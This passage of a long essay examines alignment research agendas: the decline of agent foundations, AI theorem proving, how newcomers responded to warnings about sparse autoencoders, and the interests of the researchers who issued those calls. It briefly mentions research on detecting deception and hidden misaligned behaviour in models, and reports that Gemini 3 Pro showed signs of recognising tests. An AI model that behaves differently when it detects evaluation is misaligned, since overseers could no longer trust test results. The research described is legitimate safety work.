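A reader of MIRI's strategy update predicted that MIRI would probably fail to gain much political influence but would succeed in putting people off technical research. However, Dovetail and Orthogonal both started after Soares had announced that the 2017 programme had failed. MIRI also let the team go more because it thought time was short than because it doubted the work, so people who expected AGI to take 30 years had no reason to follow its example. Many may have followed it anyway, since few outsiders could judge the mathematics themselves and MIRI's opinion was the easiest evidence to use.

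Richard Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, puts more weight on funding. In *What just happened?*, he points to the choices of Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest donor. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to groups at universities and $30 million to OpenAI. Daniel Dewey, who worked there, explained that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers and so would not attract many new people. Ngo objects that this meant relying on the judgement of researchers who did not yet take AGI risk seriously.

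This can help explain why MIRI was still small in 2019, but not why it let the team go in 2024, when it had two years of reserves. Wei Dai also disputed that a larger MIRI would have been good. He recalled that MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving AI itself with a small team, and he thought it might still have been planning that in 2016. Ngo replied that the plan began with solving agent foundations, so it could fail without hurting anyone. Open Philanthropy, which Ngo faults for neglecting theory, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and is now the only funder of Resolution, the largest theory programme so far.

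Training is slow too. Dovetail estimates that people need about six weeks to understand how the concepts relate to the research problems, and more than ten weeks to get results. A fellow on a ten-week contract therefore has about four weeks for research and will probably finish without a result. Someone studying a language model could run several experiments in that time. There are also few people to teach newcomers. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes an early round of the fellowship as an experiment, in which the organiser was partly trying to find out whether mentoring other people made sense.

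Newcomers could work on language models instead of agent foundations. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2023 that alignment is a machine-learning problem and that nobody can solve it "utterly disconnected from actual ML systems". He pointed out that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often from crude tricks, and he expected progress in alignment to come the same way. He was very sceptical of MIRI's abstract work on decision theory and of Paul Christiano's attempts to reason about neural networks mathematically.

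Aschenbrenner complained that many alignment researchers were doing theory with little connection to real models. By McAleese's figures, they were a small minority even then. The 17 people in agent foundations and the four at Christiano's Alignment Research Center made up about 7% of the field in 2022, although counting independent researchers would raise that somewhat. Aschenbrenner still wanted people to think conceptually, as long as they then tested their ideas. For example, he suggested looking for methods that don't rely on human supervision and trying them on current models. That would leave a role for people who are good at theory, but little room for agent foundations as a separate agenda.

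### Did it deliver too little?

The simplest explanation is that people lost interest because agent foundations produced little that anyone could use. Some of the best evidence for this is a comment on *What just happened?* that calls agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" without much connection to the AI systems that companies are building now. The commenter is credited with the main result of a paper behind one of MIRI's better-known results. The paper uses Löb's theorem to prove that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other.

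Another commenter doubted that success was possible. Intelligence may be too complicated for the kind of theory physics has. If so, any theory simple enough to work with will rest on absurd assumptions. The program A is a good example, since no language model chooses its next word by searching for proofs about its own code.

Ngo answered that people could have raised the same doubt before Newton, Darwin or Turing. From the outside, it is hard to tell a messy subject from one that nobody has understood yet. This is a reason not to give up early, but Ngo's examples leave out subjects that stayed messy, as Ngo partly concedes. Another commenter pointed out that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics, so engineers may have to build something before theorists can explain it. Someone else corrected this history, noting that James Watt's improved engine relied on Joseph Black's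 research on heat. The corrected history favours going back and forth between theory and experiment, which is roughly what Kosoy wants.

Very few people have worked on agent foundations, so its lack of results is hard to interpret. If an average of 15 people worked on it from 2013 to 2023, which is probably generous, they did 150 person-years of work. The 604 people on McAleese's list now do as much in three months. Failing to solve alignment in three months would not be a good reason to abandon interpretability. But the people who understood agent foundations best did some of the work on it, and two of its founding sponsors no longer expect it to produce results in time. Their judgement should count for more than the headcount, at least for anyone who shares their view of how soon AGI will arrive.

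### AI systems that prove theorems

By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If agent foundations research was too slow, these systems might make it fast enough. A reader of MIRI's announcement had made this argument in June 2024. The reader first thought dropping the agent foundations team was a serious mistake, because theory might be critical and should be ready for a time when AI could speed up the research. After talking to the team, the reader decided the team would be better off in an organisation that believed in its work.

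Resolution bases its strategy on a similar idea, which it sums up as "theory unlocks higher automation". It argues that a more principled approach gives researchers better ways to filter research directions. A computer can check every step of a proof, for instance, but if an AI system runs a thousand experiments on today's models, people still have to judge whether any of them will matter for superintelligence. 80,000 Hours interviewed Irving, now Resolution's chief scientist, about this work in 2026.

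How much AI can help depends on what the theorists spend their time on. If a theory needs d years of finding the right definitions and p years of proving things about them, and AI makes the proving s times faster, then

total time = d + p/s

If definitions take ten years and proofs take 20, proving ten times faster cuts the total from 30 years to 12, but no speed-up in proving can bring it below ten. In agent foundations, definitions may take up much of the time. Dovetail describes nearly all its ideas as "pre-mathematical", meaning that someone must first translate them into mathematics. AI systems may learn to do this too, but a translation is much harder to check than a proof. The five-and-ten problem illustrates the risk, because a proof checker would accept every step of A's reasoning even though A takes the $5 instead of the $10.

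Ngo wants more people in agent foundations but distrusts the plan to automate the work. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes him listing automated alignment researchers among the projects most similar to capabilities research. Others worry that agent foundations itself could advance capabilities. One commenter on his essay argued that scientific insights advance capabilities more than engineering tricks do because they apply more widely. Another suggested that the mathematics of rational choice may have sped up reinforcement learning by making "reward" a precise idea. Ngo thinks agent foundations helps alignment much more than capabilities, but admitted he still has to explain why. If the commenters are right, AI systems that speed up theoretical work will make this problem worse.

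AI proofs strengthen the case for theory as a first project for people who are good at noticing that a definition is wrong, and weaken it for people whose main strength is proving things that others have stated. Most newcomers don't know which group they belong to. They usually find out by working on well-defined exercises, such as Dovetail's suggestion to extend a known theorem from one time step to several, but AI systems can now do those exercises for them.

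## Did newcomers heed the calls?

Some newcomers probably heeded the calls, but nobody has measured how many. The best case to study is the March 2025 warning about SAEs. LessWrong members now write far fewer posts about SAEs than in 2024, but the number of posts had already fallen by more than half from its peak when the warning appeared. The number of academic papers on SAEs has kept increasing.

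### What would count as heeding

A newcomer heeds a call if they would have joined the crowded agenda and, because of the call, do not. Write n₀ for the number of newcomers who would have joined without the call, and n₁ for the number who actually join. If the call attracts nobody to the agenda,

number who heeded the call = n₀ − n₁

Researchers can try to count the newcomers who joined an agenda after a call to leave it (n₁), but they have to guess how many would have joined without the call (n₀). Suppose 100 newcomers joined the year before the call and 130 the year after. If 160 would have joined without the call, 30 people heeded it, even though the agenda grew. If the number instead fell from 100 to 70 because experiments kept failing, and would have fallen just as far without the call, nobody heeded it.

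Researchers had several other reasons to stop working on SAEs in early 2025. The AxBench results and the 113-task study by Kantamneni and colleagues came out within weeks of the warning. Garriga-Alonso, writing as agarriga, recalls that Lee Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs because of theoretical doubts about how language models store concepts, and began splitting up models' weights instead. A newcomer who joined that group may have left SAEs without reading the DeepMind post. New models that reason step by step also gave interpretability researchers something else to study.

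The call is hard to date exactly. Lewis Smith, the warning's first author, had questioned an assumption behind SAEs in a LessWrong post in August 2024, seven months before the warning. That post scored 235 points, twice as many as the warning, so some readers may have begun to leave before the team told them to.

Newcomers who follow the advice can also raise the count of SAE papers, because Smith and colleagues asked for more research on why SAEs fail. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests whether SAEs beat random baselines, cites the warning. In a simple count, it would still look like evidence that people had ignored the warning.

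### Posts about SAEs

LessWrong's topic page for SAEs, Bloom's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* (2024), lists posts that members have tagged with the subject. Counting them by date shows roughly how many appeared each quarter. The warning came out on 26 March 2025, so nearly all the posts from the first quarter of that year came before it.

| Quarter | Tagged posts | If the earlier decline had continued |
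|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 17 | |
| April–June 2024 | 22 | |
| July–September 2024 | 38 | |
| October–December 2024 | 23 | |
| January–March 2025 | 17 | |
| April–June 2025 | 12 | 11 |
| July–September 2025 | 6 | 8 |
| October–December 2025 | 6 | 5 |
| January–March 2026 | 6 | 3 |

The last column assumes that the number of posts would have kept falling by about a third per quarter, as it did between the summer of 2024 and the warning. That predicts 27 posts over the following year. Members wrote 30, so on this assumption the warning had no visible effect.

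Another reasonable assumption, that posts peaked seasonally in the summer of 2024, gives nearly the opposite answer. That summer may have been unusually busy because Google DeepMind released its open set of SAEs in July and a MATS cohort was at work. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier would remove a seasonal peak. By this measure there was no decline before the warning, since the first quarter of 2025 had as many posts as the first quarter of 2024. There were 100 posts in the year to the end of March 2025 and 30 in the next year. If the number would otherwise have stayed at 100, the warning could explain the 70% fall. However, SAEs had only one busy summer, which is too little data to tell a seasonal peak from the height of their popularity.

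Readers, like writers, lost interest. Nine of the 17 posts from the first quarter of 2025 scored more than 20 points, but only two of the 12 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 did. A newcomer looking for an audience could have noticed the drop without reading any argument about marginal value.

Counting posts is also a poor substitute for counting people. Members apply the tags themselves, and one tagged post argues that language models are probably not conscious. As a technique matures, researchers may also submit finished papers to conferences instead of posting early results on a forum.

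### Papers about SAEs

The number of papers on sparse autoencoders did increase. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) surveys 138 studies of their use in language processing: one from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026 (before 12 October).

The survey warns against reading these figures as a growth curve, because it covers only a selection of studies from a larger pool and dates each one by its published version. A 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts as 2025. This delay can completely hide a reaction. The study that found readable features in randomly initialised models was already public in 2025, but the survey lists it under 2026. Someone could have finished an SAE project before the warning, moved to another subject straight away, and still appear in these figures as an SAE researcher in 2026.

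The papers' subjects are a little more informative, because Smith and colleagues wanted less work on improving the basic trade-off in SAE design. Studies mainly about SAE design made up 28% of the survey's total for 2024, 23% for 2025 and 15% for 2026. The decline looks like people taking the advice, but about a third of the latest drop comes from growth in work on speech and multimodal models (those that handle images or sound as well as text), which went from one study to 11. Without those studies, the share of design studies still fell from 23% to 18%, but their number fell only from 12 to 10, which could easily be due to chance.

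For interpretability as a whole, the July 2026 history of the field used earlier has yearly counts from arXiv. Its search terms covered mechanistic interpretability, SAEs and probing, and found 257 papers in 2024 and 657 in 2025. The same history counted papers on RLHF and related ways of training models on people's preferences. Nobody had issued a comparable warning about that work in 2025, so it can serve as a comparison:

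relative growth = (657 / 257) ÷ (1,777 / 1,010) ≈ 1.45

Interpretability grew about 45% more than preference training. This difference is not a sound measure of the warning's effect, because the two subjects were already growing at different rates. In the previous year, papers on preference training had nearly quadrupled while interpretability papers had roughly doubled. Attributing the difference to the warning would also imply that it drew people into interpretability, which is hard to believe.

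Another problem is that the search terms include probing, which had outperformed SAEs in the DeepMind experiment. A newcomer who followed the experiment's results and switched from SAEs to linear probes would still be counted.

Growth in machine learning as a whole can also hide a loss of interest in an agenda. ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 submissions and 5,357 accepted papers, up from 11,603 and 3,704 the year before. An agenda therefore needed about 45% more accepted papers to keep its share of the conference. If the number of accepted papers on SAEs had risen from 40 to 50, a 25% increase, their share would still have fallen by about a seventh.

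So the figures are equally compatible with nobody heeding the warning and with the warning turning away many newcomers, whose places were taken by people from other parts of machine learning. The posts make the second possibility slightly more likely among LessWrong members, who were the most likely to have read the warning.

### When later calls could show up

Conference papers appear many months after researchers decide what to work on. ICLR's *Call for Papers* set a deadline of 24 September 2025 for the 2026 conference, six months after the SAE warning, which was enough time for a newcomer to finish a different project. The NeurIPS 2025 deadline was in May, seven weeks after the warning, when most authors would already have been writing up their work.

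No paper submitted to ICLR 2026 could reflect the December 2025 essay on pragmatic interpretability. ICML's deadline was in late January 2026, about eight weeks after the essay, which was perhaps enough time to rewrite an introduction. The first realistic tests are NeurIPS 2026 and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML, which had a deadline of 8 May. The workshop also accepted papers that ICML had already taken or that NeurIPS was still reviewing, so adding up submissions would count some projects twice.

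ICLR 2027 would allow more time, but ICLR now lets "new authors" submit only one paper each and everyone else at most 20. That limit alone could reduce the number of papers from new authors, the group that matters most here. Counting people instead of papers would partly avoid this problem.

The essay did change what people were arguing about. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that over 600 people attended the previous workshop, at NeurIPS 2025, and say they designed the 2026 programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. Newcomers who went to Seoul could hardly have missed the disagreement. But a debate with good speakers on both sides may not reduce the number of people working on reverse-engineering.

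The effect of calls toward theory is harder to measure because there are few papers to count. The conference tracker lists 27 papers on agent foundations since 2019, fewer than four a year. If the average were four a year, eight or more would appear by chance in about one year out of 20, so even a doubling after Wentworth's December 2024 essay would be weak evidence that newcomers had heeded it. Wentworth was also mainly addressing people who recruit researchers, and a physicist recruited in 2025 might not publish anything for years. Ngo's essay dates from August 2026, too late to affect any of the conferences discussed here except ICLR 2027.

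Such counts may never capture responses to Dai's call. Nobody tags papers as work on illegible problems, and once enough people recognise a problem for it to have a label, Dai would suggest considering another one.

### Who could have heard them?

Most people who write safety papers may never have come across the calls. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 in the conference tracker have a confirmed link to a listed safety organisation, training programme or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. The safety organisations publish more papers every year, but outsiders have increased their output much faster.

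The figure of 150 allows a rough estimate of how much a call by itself could reduce the number of SAE papers. Suppose people with a link to the listed organisations are as likely as anyone else to work on SAEs. If all of them stopped and nobody else reacted, the number of SAE papers would fall by about 16%. If the conference also had 45% more papers, as ICLR did, the number of SAE papers would still rise by around 22%.

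This estimate could be wrong in either direction. SAEs first became popular among people concerned with AI safety, so the listed organisations probably account for more than 16% of SAE papers. Affiliation and funding are also imperfect guides to who reads LessWrong, since a doctoral student with no safety grant can read it every day and an engineer at Google DeepMind may never open it. Warnings also reach people through references, supervisors and reviewers. For example, a reviewer influenced by a warning may ask a student who has never heard of it to compare an SAE with a linear probe.

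### What the training programmes did

The calls are aimed most directly at people in programmes such as MATS, where newcomers only partly choose what they work on. About 90 participants worked with 40 mentors in the summer 2024 cohort. Three of the first 15 papers that MATS lists for that cohort are about SAEs, and Nanda is an author of two of them.

For the next cohort, from January to March 2025, MATS deliberately reduced the proportion of interpretability research and increased evaluations, oversight and control. This shift began before Smith and colleagues published their SAE warning in the last week of March, so someone comparing only projects from before and after the warning could easily credit them with a decision MATS had already made.

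In the same cohort, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors and asked for 223 participants between them, but the programme had room for about 80 participants. An independent advisory board helped MATS choose the mentors. With nearly three requests for every place, the people choosing mentors could change the mix of agendas without persuading any newcomers to switch. A participant who had hoped to do interpretability might have ended up in evaluations because there was a place there.

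This also limits what we can infer from project lists. The winter 2026 cohort had 87 participants and more than 50 mentors. MATS (2026) chose spotlight talks that included one on bringing out hidden behaviours in language models and another on uncovering misaligned models by fine-tuning a small number of parameters. Both are close to the tests the DeepMind team had recommended in December. But applications usually open several months before a cohort starts, so these participants had almost certainly applied before the essay was published. The essay could still have influenced the project plans they wrote during the programme.

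The summer 2026 cohort was the first whose applicants could have read the essay before applying. It was also the largest, with 120 participants and 100 mentors according to MATS's *summer 2026*. That is 1.2 participants per mentor, down from about 2.3 in summer 2024, so newcomers probably had a wider choice of agendas.

This MATS cohort is a bad one for a before-and-after comparison, though. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of its admissions, explains that MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, whereas each research stream had previously reviewed its own. A change in who got in could therefore come from the new procedure. Applicants' preferences are also hard to interpret because people could choose several tracks, and someone interested in SAEs and someone interested in AI control would probably both have chosen "empirical". The theory track is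 more useful, since a rise in the share of applicants choosing it would be some evidence that calls to move into theory were working.

SPAR, which offered 137 projects in spring 2026, uses finer labels, but a project can have several. For example, SPAR tags one project, supervised by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at Berkeley, as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Participants look for internal signs of deception so that a system can stop a harmful action before the model takes it. A newcomer who chose this project has joined one of the field's largest agendas and is also doing roughly what the DeepMind team asked for.

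Some newcomers still get SAE projects. Anthropic reported that participants in its fellowship programme were developing a new kind of SAE in June 2026. Their mentors considered the technique valuable, which probably influenced them more than a year-old post from another company.

### What newcomers say

No one seems to have published a survey in which a cohort of trainees said which agenda they would have chosen if they had not heard a particular call. A few people have described their own choices.

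In *Pick your contrarianism at the right level of abstraction*, Nottingham recalls taking the ARENA programming course in 2024, when interpretability seemed to be the most popular subject in AI safety and SAEs the most popular subject within interpretability. Nottingham decided not to work on interpretability because it did not seem neglected. This was before the DeepMind team's warning, and Nottingham does not mention any public call to leave the field.

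If many newcomers leave crowded agendas on their own, the calls from senior researchers add less than they seem to. But the room was full of people who had chosen a crowded agenda. Only newcomers who place a high value on neglected work will leave because an agenda is crowded, while others may take the crowd as a sign that the work is good.

Nottingham now thinks newcomers can apply the same instinct inside a popular agenda by finding its most neglected problem. Stefan Heimersheim, for example, stayed in interpretability and wrote in a research biography that focusing on neglected ideas "just means I avoid doing plain SAE projects". A newcomer could also go into SAEs and look for an unusual project there. Nottingham suggests this could lead to work like Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

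A reader replied that the argument has no stopping point, since no two people in SAE research do exactly the same thing and everyone is therefore unusual at some level. The reader is right that this makes the rule hard to use, and it also makes it hard to define what counts as heeding the call. Heimersheim avoided the crowded technique, but in a count of interpretability researchers he would appear to have stayed in the field.

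Another newcomer, a former quantitative trader who had spent about a month trying to learn AI safety, had read Nanda's advice to aim for understanding that is reliably useful. At first the advice seemed too obvious to need saying. After using an AI model to summarise nearly 4,000 safety papers, the newcomer decided that most were not substantive and saw why Nanda kept repeating the advice. This is the clearest sign of a newcomer taking in one of these messages. The newcomer went on to study how to remove political bias from a Chinese language model, but it is unclear from the account what they would have done otherwise.

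Arthur Conmy, who is not a newcomer, worked on the DeepMind team's initial SAE experiments and saw the results before the warning appeared. In the discussion of the warning, he said he had done little mechanistic interpretability since those experiments and had turned to evaluations and other work on models' internals. Newcomers who repeat such experiments may also change direction because of what they find.

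agarriga describes the social side. People now say in conversation that SAEs don't work, with the implication that one should do something else, and he thinks the DeepMind post was the turning point. He also attributes much of the earlier enthusiasm to Nanda's charisma and the number of excitable young people Nanda was mentoring. If that is right, some newcomers entered the agenda by following the same person who later advised against it, and they may have left in the same way. His account fits the fall in posts, but he admits that he did not follow the peak of the excitement in 2024, so his sense of when opinion turned may not be reliable.

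### Changing topics is expensive

Economists have studied how hard it is to move scientists from one subject to another. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Scientists choose the topics of most of the grants they apply for, but the NIH also sets aside money for topics the agency chooses. Myers examined how the amount of money on offer and the distance between a topic and a scientist's earlier work affected who applied.

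Getting a scientist to move to even a slightly different topic took a lot of money. But the targeted grants also seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

Newcomers should be easier to redirect than these scientists because they have less to lose. Nottingham had not yet started a research career in interpretability and could avoid it without giving anything up. After two SAE papers, a researcher has working code, a mentor who knows the subject and a reputation in it, and would lose some of each by leaving. This is a good reason to address calls to people choosing a first project, but it also means that each cohort is easy to persuade only for a short time.

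Myers studied offers of money, though, and an essay offers none. The closest equivalents in alignment are a funded place at MATS or a grant from the UK's Alignment Project. Many applicants may have proposed work they already wanted to do. Myers's method would help separate them from those who changed topic for the funding, by measuring how far each proposal departs from the applicant's earlier papers.

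For essays, an experiment would be better. An introductory course could have a random half of its students read a call and the other half read an unrelated essay, then later compare which agendas they apply to join. Suppose 30% would normally choose interpretability and the call reduces this to 20%. The course would need about 290 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A MATS cohort of 120 is far too small, but a large introductory course could reach that number over a few rounds.

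## Do the callers have interests of their own?

All the senior researchers who made these calls work in the field they advise on, and most recommend something close to their own work. There is no public evidence that any of them argued in bad faith. But a newcomer who can't judge the technical arguments has to decide how far to trust the researcher making them, who often gains or loses something if people take the advice.

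### How a position can bend advice

The most obvious interest is recruitment. A researcher with a new agenda needs colleagues, students and reviewers who understand it. Mentors also compete for the same newcomers. At MATS in early 2025, they asked for nearly three times as many participants as the programme could take. In its December 2025 essay, the Google DeepMind team called on people to join it in pragmatic work.

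Established researchers may also benefit if fewer people enter their agenda, because they face less competition for results, conference places and jobs. This interest is weaker for people who make research tools, since they want others to use those tools.

People who start an agenda usually get its easiest results, and they keep the reputation from those results even if the agenda later declines. They have less to lose by leaving than they did a few years earlier. They may also find the remaining work dull and decide that it is unimportant, though they could be right, given diminishing returns.

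An employer can influence researchers' advice without giving orders. Researchers at an AI company see that company's problems every day, get praise for solving them, and rely on the company for pay and computing power. They may come to believe those are the problems everyone should work on.

Personal taste can have the same effect. People get good at the problems they enjoy and then find it hard to believe that other problems matter more. A commenter on the DeepMind essay who mostly follows curiosity admitted that some of the interests this led to, such as early cryptocurrency, might have done more harm than good.

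Loyalty to an agenda discourages researchers from calling on others to leave it, unlike a wish for less competition. Someone who built an agenda has code, students and a reputation that depend on it, and may keep defending it after the evidence has turned against it. In the comments on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai warned about this "natural institutional and personal momentum", which can keep people working on a problem after the reason for choosing it has gone.

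None of this requires conscious dishonesty. As Richard Ngo argues in *What just happened?*, people can nearly always find a scenario in which their own work matters, and incentives lead them to the scenarios that suit them.

Critics can rationalise just as easily. If the DeepMind team had kept recommending SAEs, a critic could have blamed loyalty. When the team warned against them instead, a critic could say it had already been rewarded for its work on them. If some interest could explain either piece of advice, identifying one is very weak evidence of whether the advice is good.

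### What happens after a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested whether leading scientists affect who works in their fields. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Using software that compares the words and subject labels of papers, they identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently worked. They then compared these with 31,142 similar subfields in which the leading scientist was still alive.

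After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield relative to the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The total number of papers rose by about 5%, but the estimate is compatible with no change.

Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the dead scientist's rivals within it. These newcomers were mostly experienced scientists, and they applied newer ideas from elsewhere to the subfield's usual questions. The number of outsiders' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

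Few of the scientists had the formal power to keep outsiders away. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a famous researcher. Outsiders published about 13% more papers after the death of a scientist whose citation count was above average for the group, and about 4% more after the death of one with a lower count. The increase also seemed smaller where the scientist's collaborators sat on grant panels or held much of the subfield's funding, but these differences were mostly too uncertain to rely on.

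This is some evidence that senior people can discourage others from entering a field without trying to. A senior researcher who publicly tells newcomers to stay out could plausibly discourage more of them.

But this doesn't mean science would be better off without its leaders. The outsiders did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in the working-paper version that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long", but in the published article they called the effect on society ambiguous, partly because a leader can help a young field agree on assumptions and methods.

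The comparison with alignment is loose. A typical subfield in the study was a small part of a large, mature science, with about 76 papers at the time of the death. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences that are organised differently, and they leave open whether the results hold for research in companies, where much alignment work takes place. After the DeepMind team stepped back from SAEs, LessWrong members wrote fewer posts about them while the number of academic papers grew. This may be the same pattern, but nobody has shown that the academics had been staying away because of the team. Unlike a scientist who has died, the team's members can also still give advice, answer questions and release tools.

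### Five callers compared

The table lists the best-known callers' advice alongside their own work. The last two columns are guesses about incentives, and none of the callers has said these were their motives.

| Caller | What to leave | What to join | Own work | Could gain | Could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's interpretability team | Designing better SAEs; for most people, full reverse-engineering | Pragmatic interpretability | SAEs in 2024, then pragmatic projects | Colleagues in its new direction | Standing of its earlier SAE work |
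| John Wentworth | Most popular alignment agendas | The core problems, with recruits at the level of a physics postdoc | Mostly theory | Colleagues and status for his kind of theory | Goodwill of mainstream researchers and funders |
| Richard Ngo | Evaluations and other work he considers political; promoting "alignment research" as a whole | Deep scientific research, including agent foundations | Formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, now agent foundations | Colleagues and support for theory | Friendships and influence at AI companies |
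| Wei Dai | Problems that leaders can easily see | Making hidden problems visible | Making hidden problems visible | Attention for problems he has raised for years | Little |
| Leo Gao | Nothing; asks people not to give up on full understanding | Ambitious interpretability | SAEs, then models with few connections, at OpenAI | Recruits and prestige for his agenda | Support for his agenda, if the field turns pragmatic |

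All five callers recommend roughly the work they now do. This is weak evidence of bias, because honest people also try to work on what they think matters most. The DeepMind team stands out because it also warned people away from work it had recently been doing.

### Does Google need pragmatic interpretability?

In an appendix to the December essay, the Google DeepMind team denied the suggestion that it was making these arguments to prove itself useful to Google. It wrote that it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact and thinks this is the best approach. It added that people outside the large AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for broadly the same thing.

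The second part of the answer is stronger because readers can check it. If people who don't work for Google reach the same conclusion, a Google salary isn't needed to explain it. Gao also works for a large AI company but recommends nearly the opposite, so working for such a company can't by itself explain either view.

Google may still have influenced the team less directly. Pragmatic work can be very useful to a company about to release a model. For example, the team searched records of Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour, and Google briefly discussed the results in the model's safety report. The team found some signs that the model recognised tests, and also what looked like frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". This is reasonable safety research, and Google would also want someone to do it.

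Most newcomers can't see such records. The team says it mostly left out of its advice its own advantages, such as access to the newest models and plenty of computing power. It also argues that simple methods suit outsiders particularly well because they need less computing power. That is true of prompting and linear probes, but a university student should still check whether a project depends on data that only a company has.

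The team's advice seems to have gone against its own preferences. It wrote that interpretability researchers, including its own members, have a strong bias towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques, yet it told people to try prompting first. It also said it had made significant tactical errors in its SAE research. A commenter who had criticised mechanistic interpretability for years remarked, "Most people pivot quietly," and thanked Nanda for the essay.

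### Taste, theory and loyalty

Thomas Kwa made the most direct accusation of bias in a review of *The Field of AI Alignment*. Kwa thought 80% of the essay was Wentworth, who likes physics-style approaches, complaining that the average alignment researcher has different taste.

Some details in the essay support this reading. Wentworth wants people with broad technical knowledge like his own. He mentions that someone found his list of studies "uncannily similar" to a recommended do-it-yourself doctorate. People easily overrate their own training. But Wentworth has also tried to train people without this background, which gives him a reason besides taste for preferring it, although he doesn't say how many people he trained or how they did.

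Taste can also contain knowledge. An experienced physicist's sense that a problem is promising partly reflects which approaches have worked in physics before. Wentworth and Kwa disagree about whether researchers' taste is reliable in alignment, where hardly anyone has seen a core problem solved.

Ngo's advice also matches his research. In the discussion of the DeepMind essay, he said he was developing a theory of "coalitional agency", inspired largely by the strategic failures of effective altruism and AI safety. The same experiences therefore led to both his criticism of the field and his current agenda, so it isn't surprising that his criticism and advice fit together.

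While writing *What just happened?*, he went back to an old post by Adam Shimi, one of the few early discussions of why the alignment community criticised AI companies so little. He found that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he was afraid the community would alienate OpenAI, which he joined in 2021. He now calls his past self sycophantic. Few people would ever have asked him about the vote, but it is the clearest case among the five of an interest changing what a senior researcher did.

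Dai has been unusually open about how closely his advice fits his record. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, he describes much of his intellectual output as the kind of work he recommends. When he first made the argument, he said the considerations behind it had probably been guiding his choice of problems intuitively, and that he had only just become conscious of them. He may have sensed a good reason before he could state it, or found one afterward for what he was already doing, and the two would feel the same to him.

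A sceptical commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* put the second possibility less kindly: "Navel-gazers think it's essential to navel-gaze. News at 11." The commenter worried that Dai would draw scarce talent away from urgent problems, and asked for examples of problems that had once looked like navel-gazing and now seemed obviously important. The request is a better response than the joke, because examples would help settle whether Dai is right, whatever his motives.

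Gao's case is closest to loyalty. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* relies mainly on a result from Gao's own team as evidence of progress. Gao also wants the field to reward rigour much more, since researchers have little reason to apply a stricter test if their results will then look no more impressive than earlier ones. This may well be good for the field, but it would also benefit Gao's team, which already uses a stricter test than earlier work did.

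Other parts of the essay make loyalty a less convincing explanation. Gao praises several routes to full understanding that other groups are pursuing, including Anthropic's. Gao also thanks Nanda for comments on a draft, so the best-known advocate of the opposing view had a chance to point out mistakes before publication. Gao had also changed methods once already, after helping develop a widely used SAE design, which suggests more loyalty to the goal of full understanding than to any one technique.

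### Did the callers follow their own advice?

People who act on their own advice probably believe it, although they can still be wrong. Ngo works on the kind of theory he recommends, and Gao on ambitious interpretability. Wentworth's advice is mostly for people who recruit researchers, so his own choice of project is a poor test of it. Dai has spent years making problems visible, but he also thinks people should consider moving on once that happens. He says some of his problems have become more visible, but doesn't say whether he has stopped working on them.

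The DeepMind team did move towards the work it recommended. For example, it supervised two MATS participants who compared a model before and after it learned to reason step by step. The two versions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. The earlier model could continue well from "Wait" but was bad at placing it. The participants built a hybrid in which the earlier model wrote the text and the reasoning model determined when to go back, and it recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

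On 19 December 2025, less than three weeks after publishing its case for pragmatic work, the team released a large new collection of SAEs. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), called it the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab, to the company's knowledge. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters to make it. All six people who wrote the technical paper had also put their names to the March warning about SAEs.

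The release covers ten versions of Google's Gemma 3 model, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a basic and a chat version. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's own post, lists the contents:

- SAEs for three places in every layer of every model. Each place has four standard SAEs, which differ in the number of features and in how many are active at once, so each layer has 12.
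- Transcoders for every layer. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to imitate one of the model's processing steps instead of rewriting a single set of activations.
- Larger sets for four layers of each model, including SAEs with about a million features.
- Crosscoders, which look for features spread over several layers, for all the models, and transcoders that work across layers for the two smallest sizes.

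The release of new SAEs is mostly not a reversal, since Smith and colleagues had kept SAEs as a tool in March. The team trained the new SAEs with a version of the Matryoshka method, which it had found encouraging in March, and repeated in the release post that basic research on SAEs was no longer a priority. A single large release can also save many other people from training their own.

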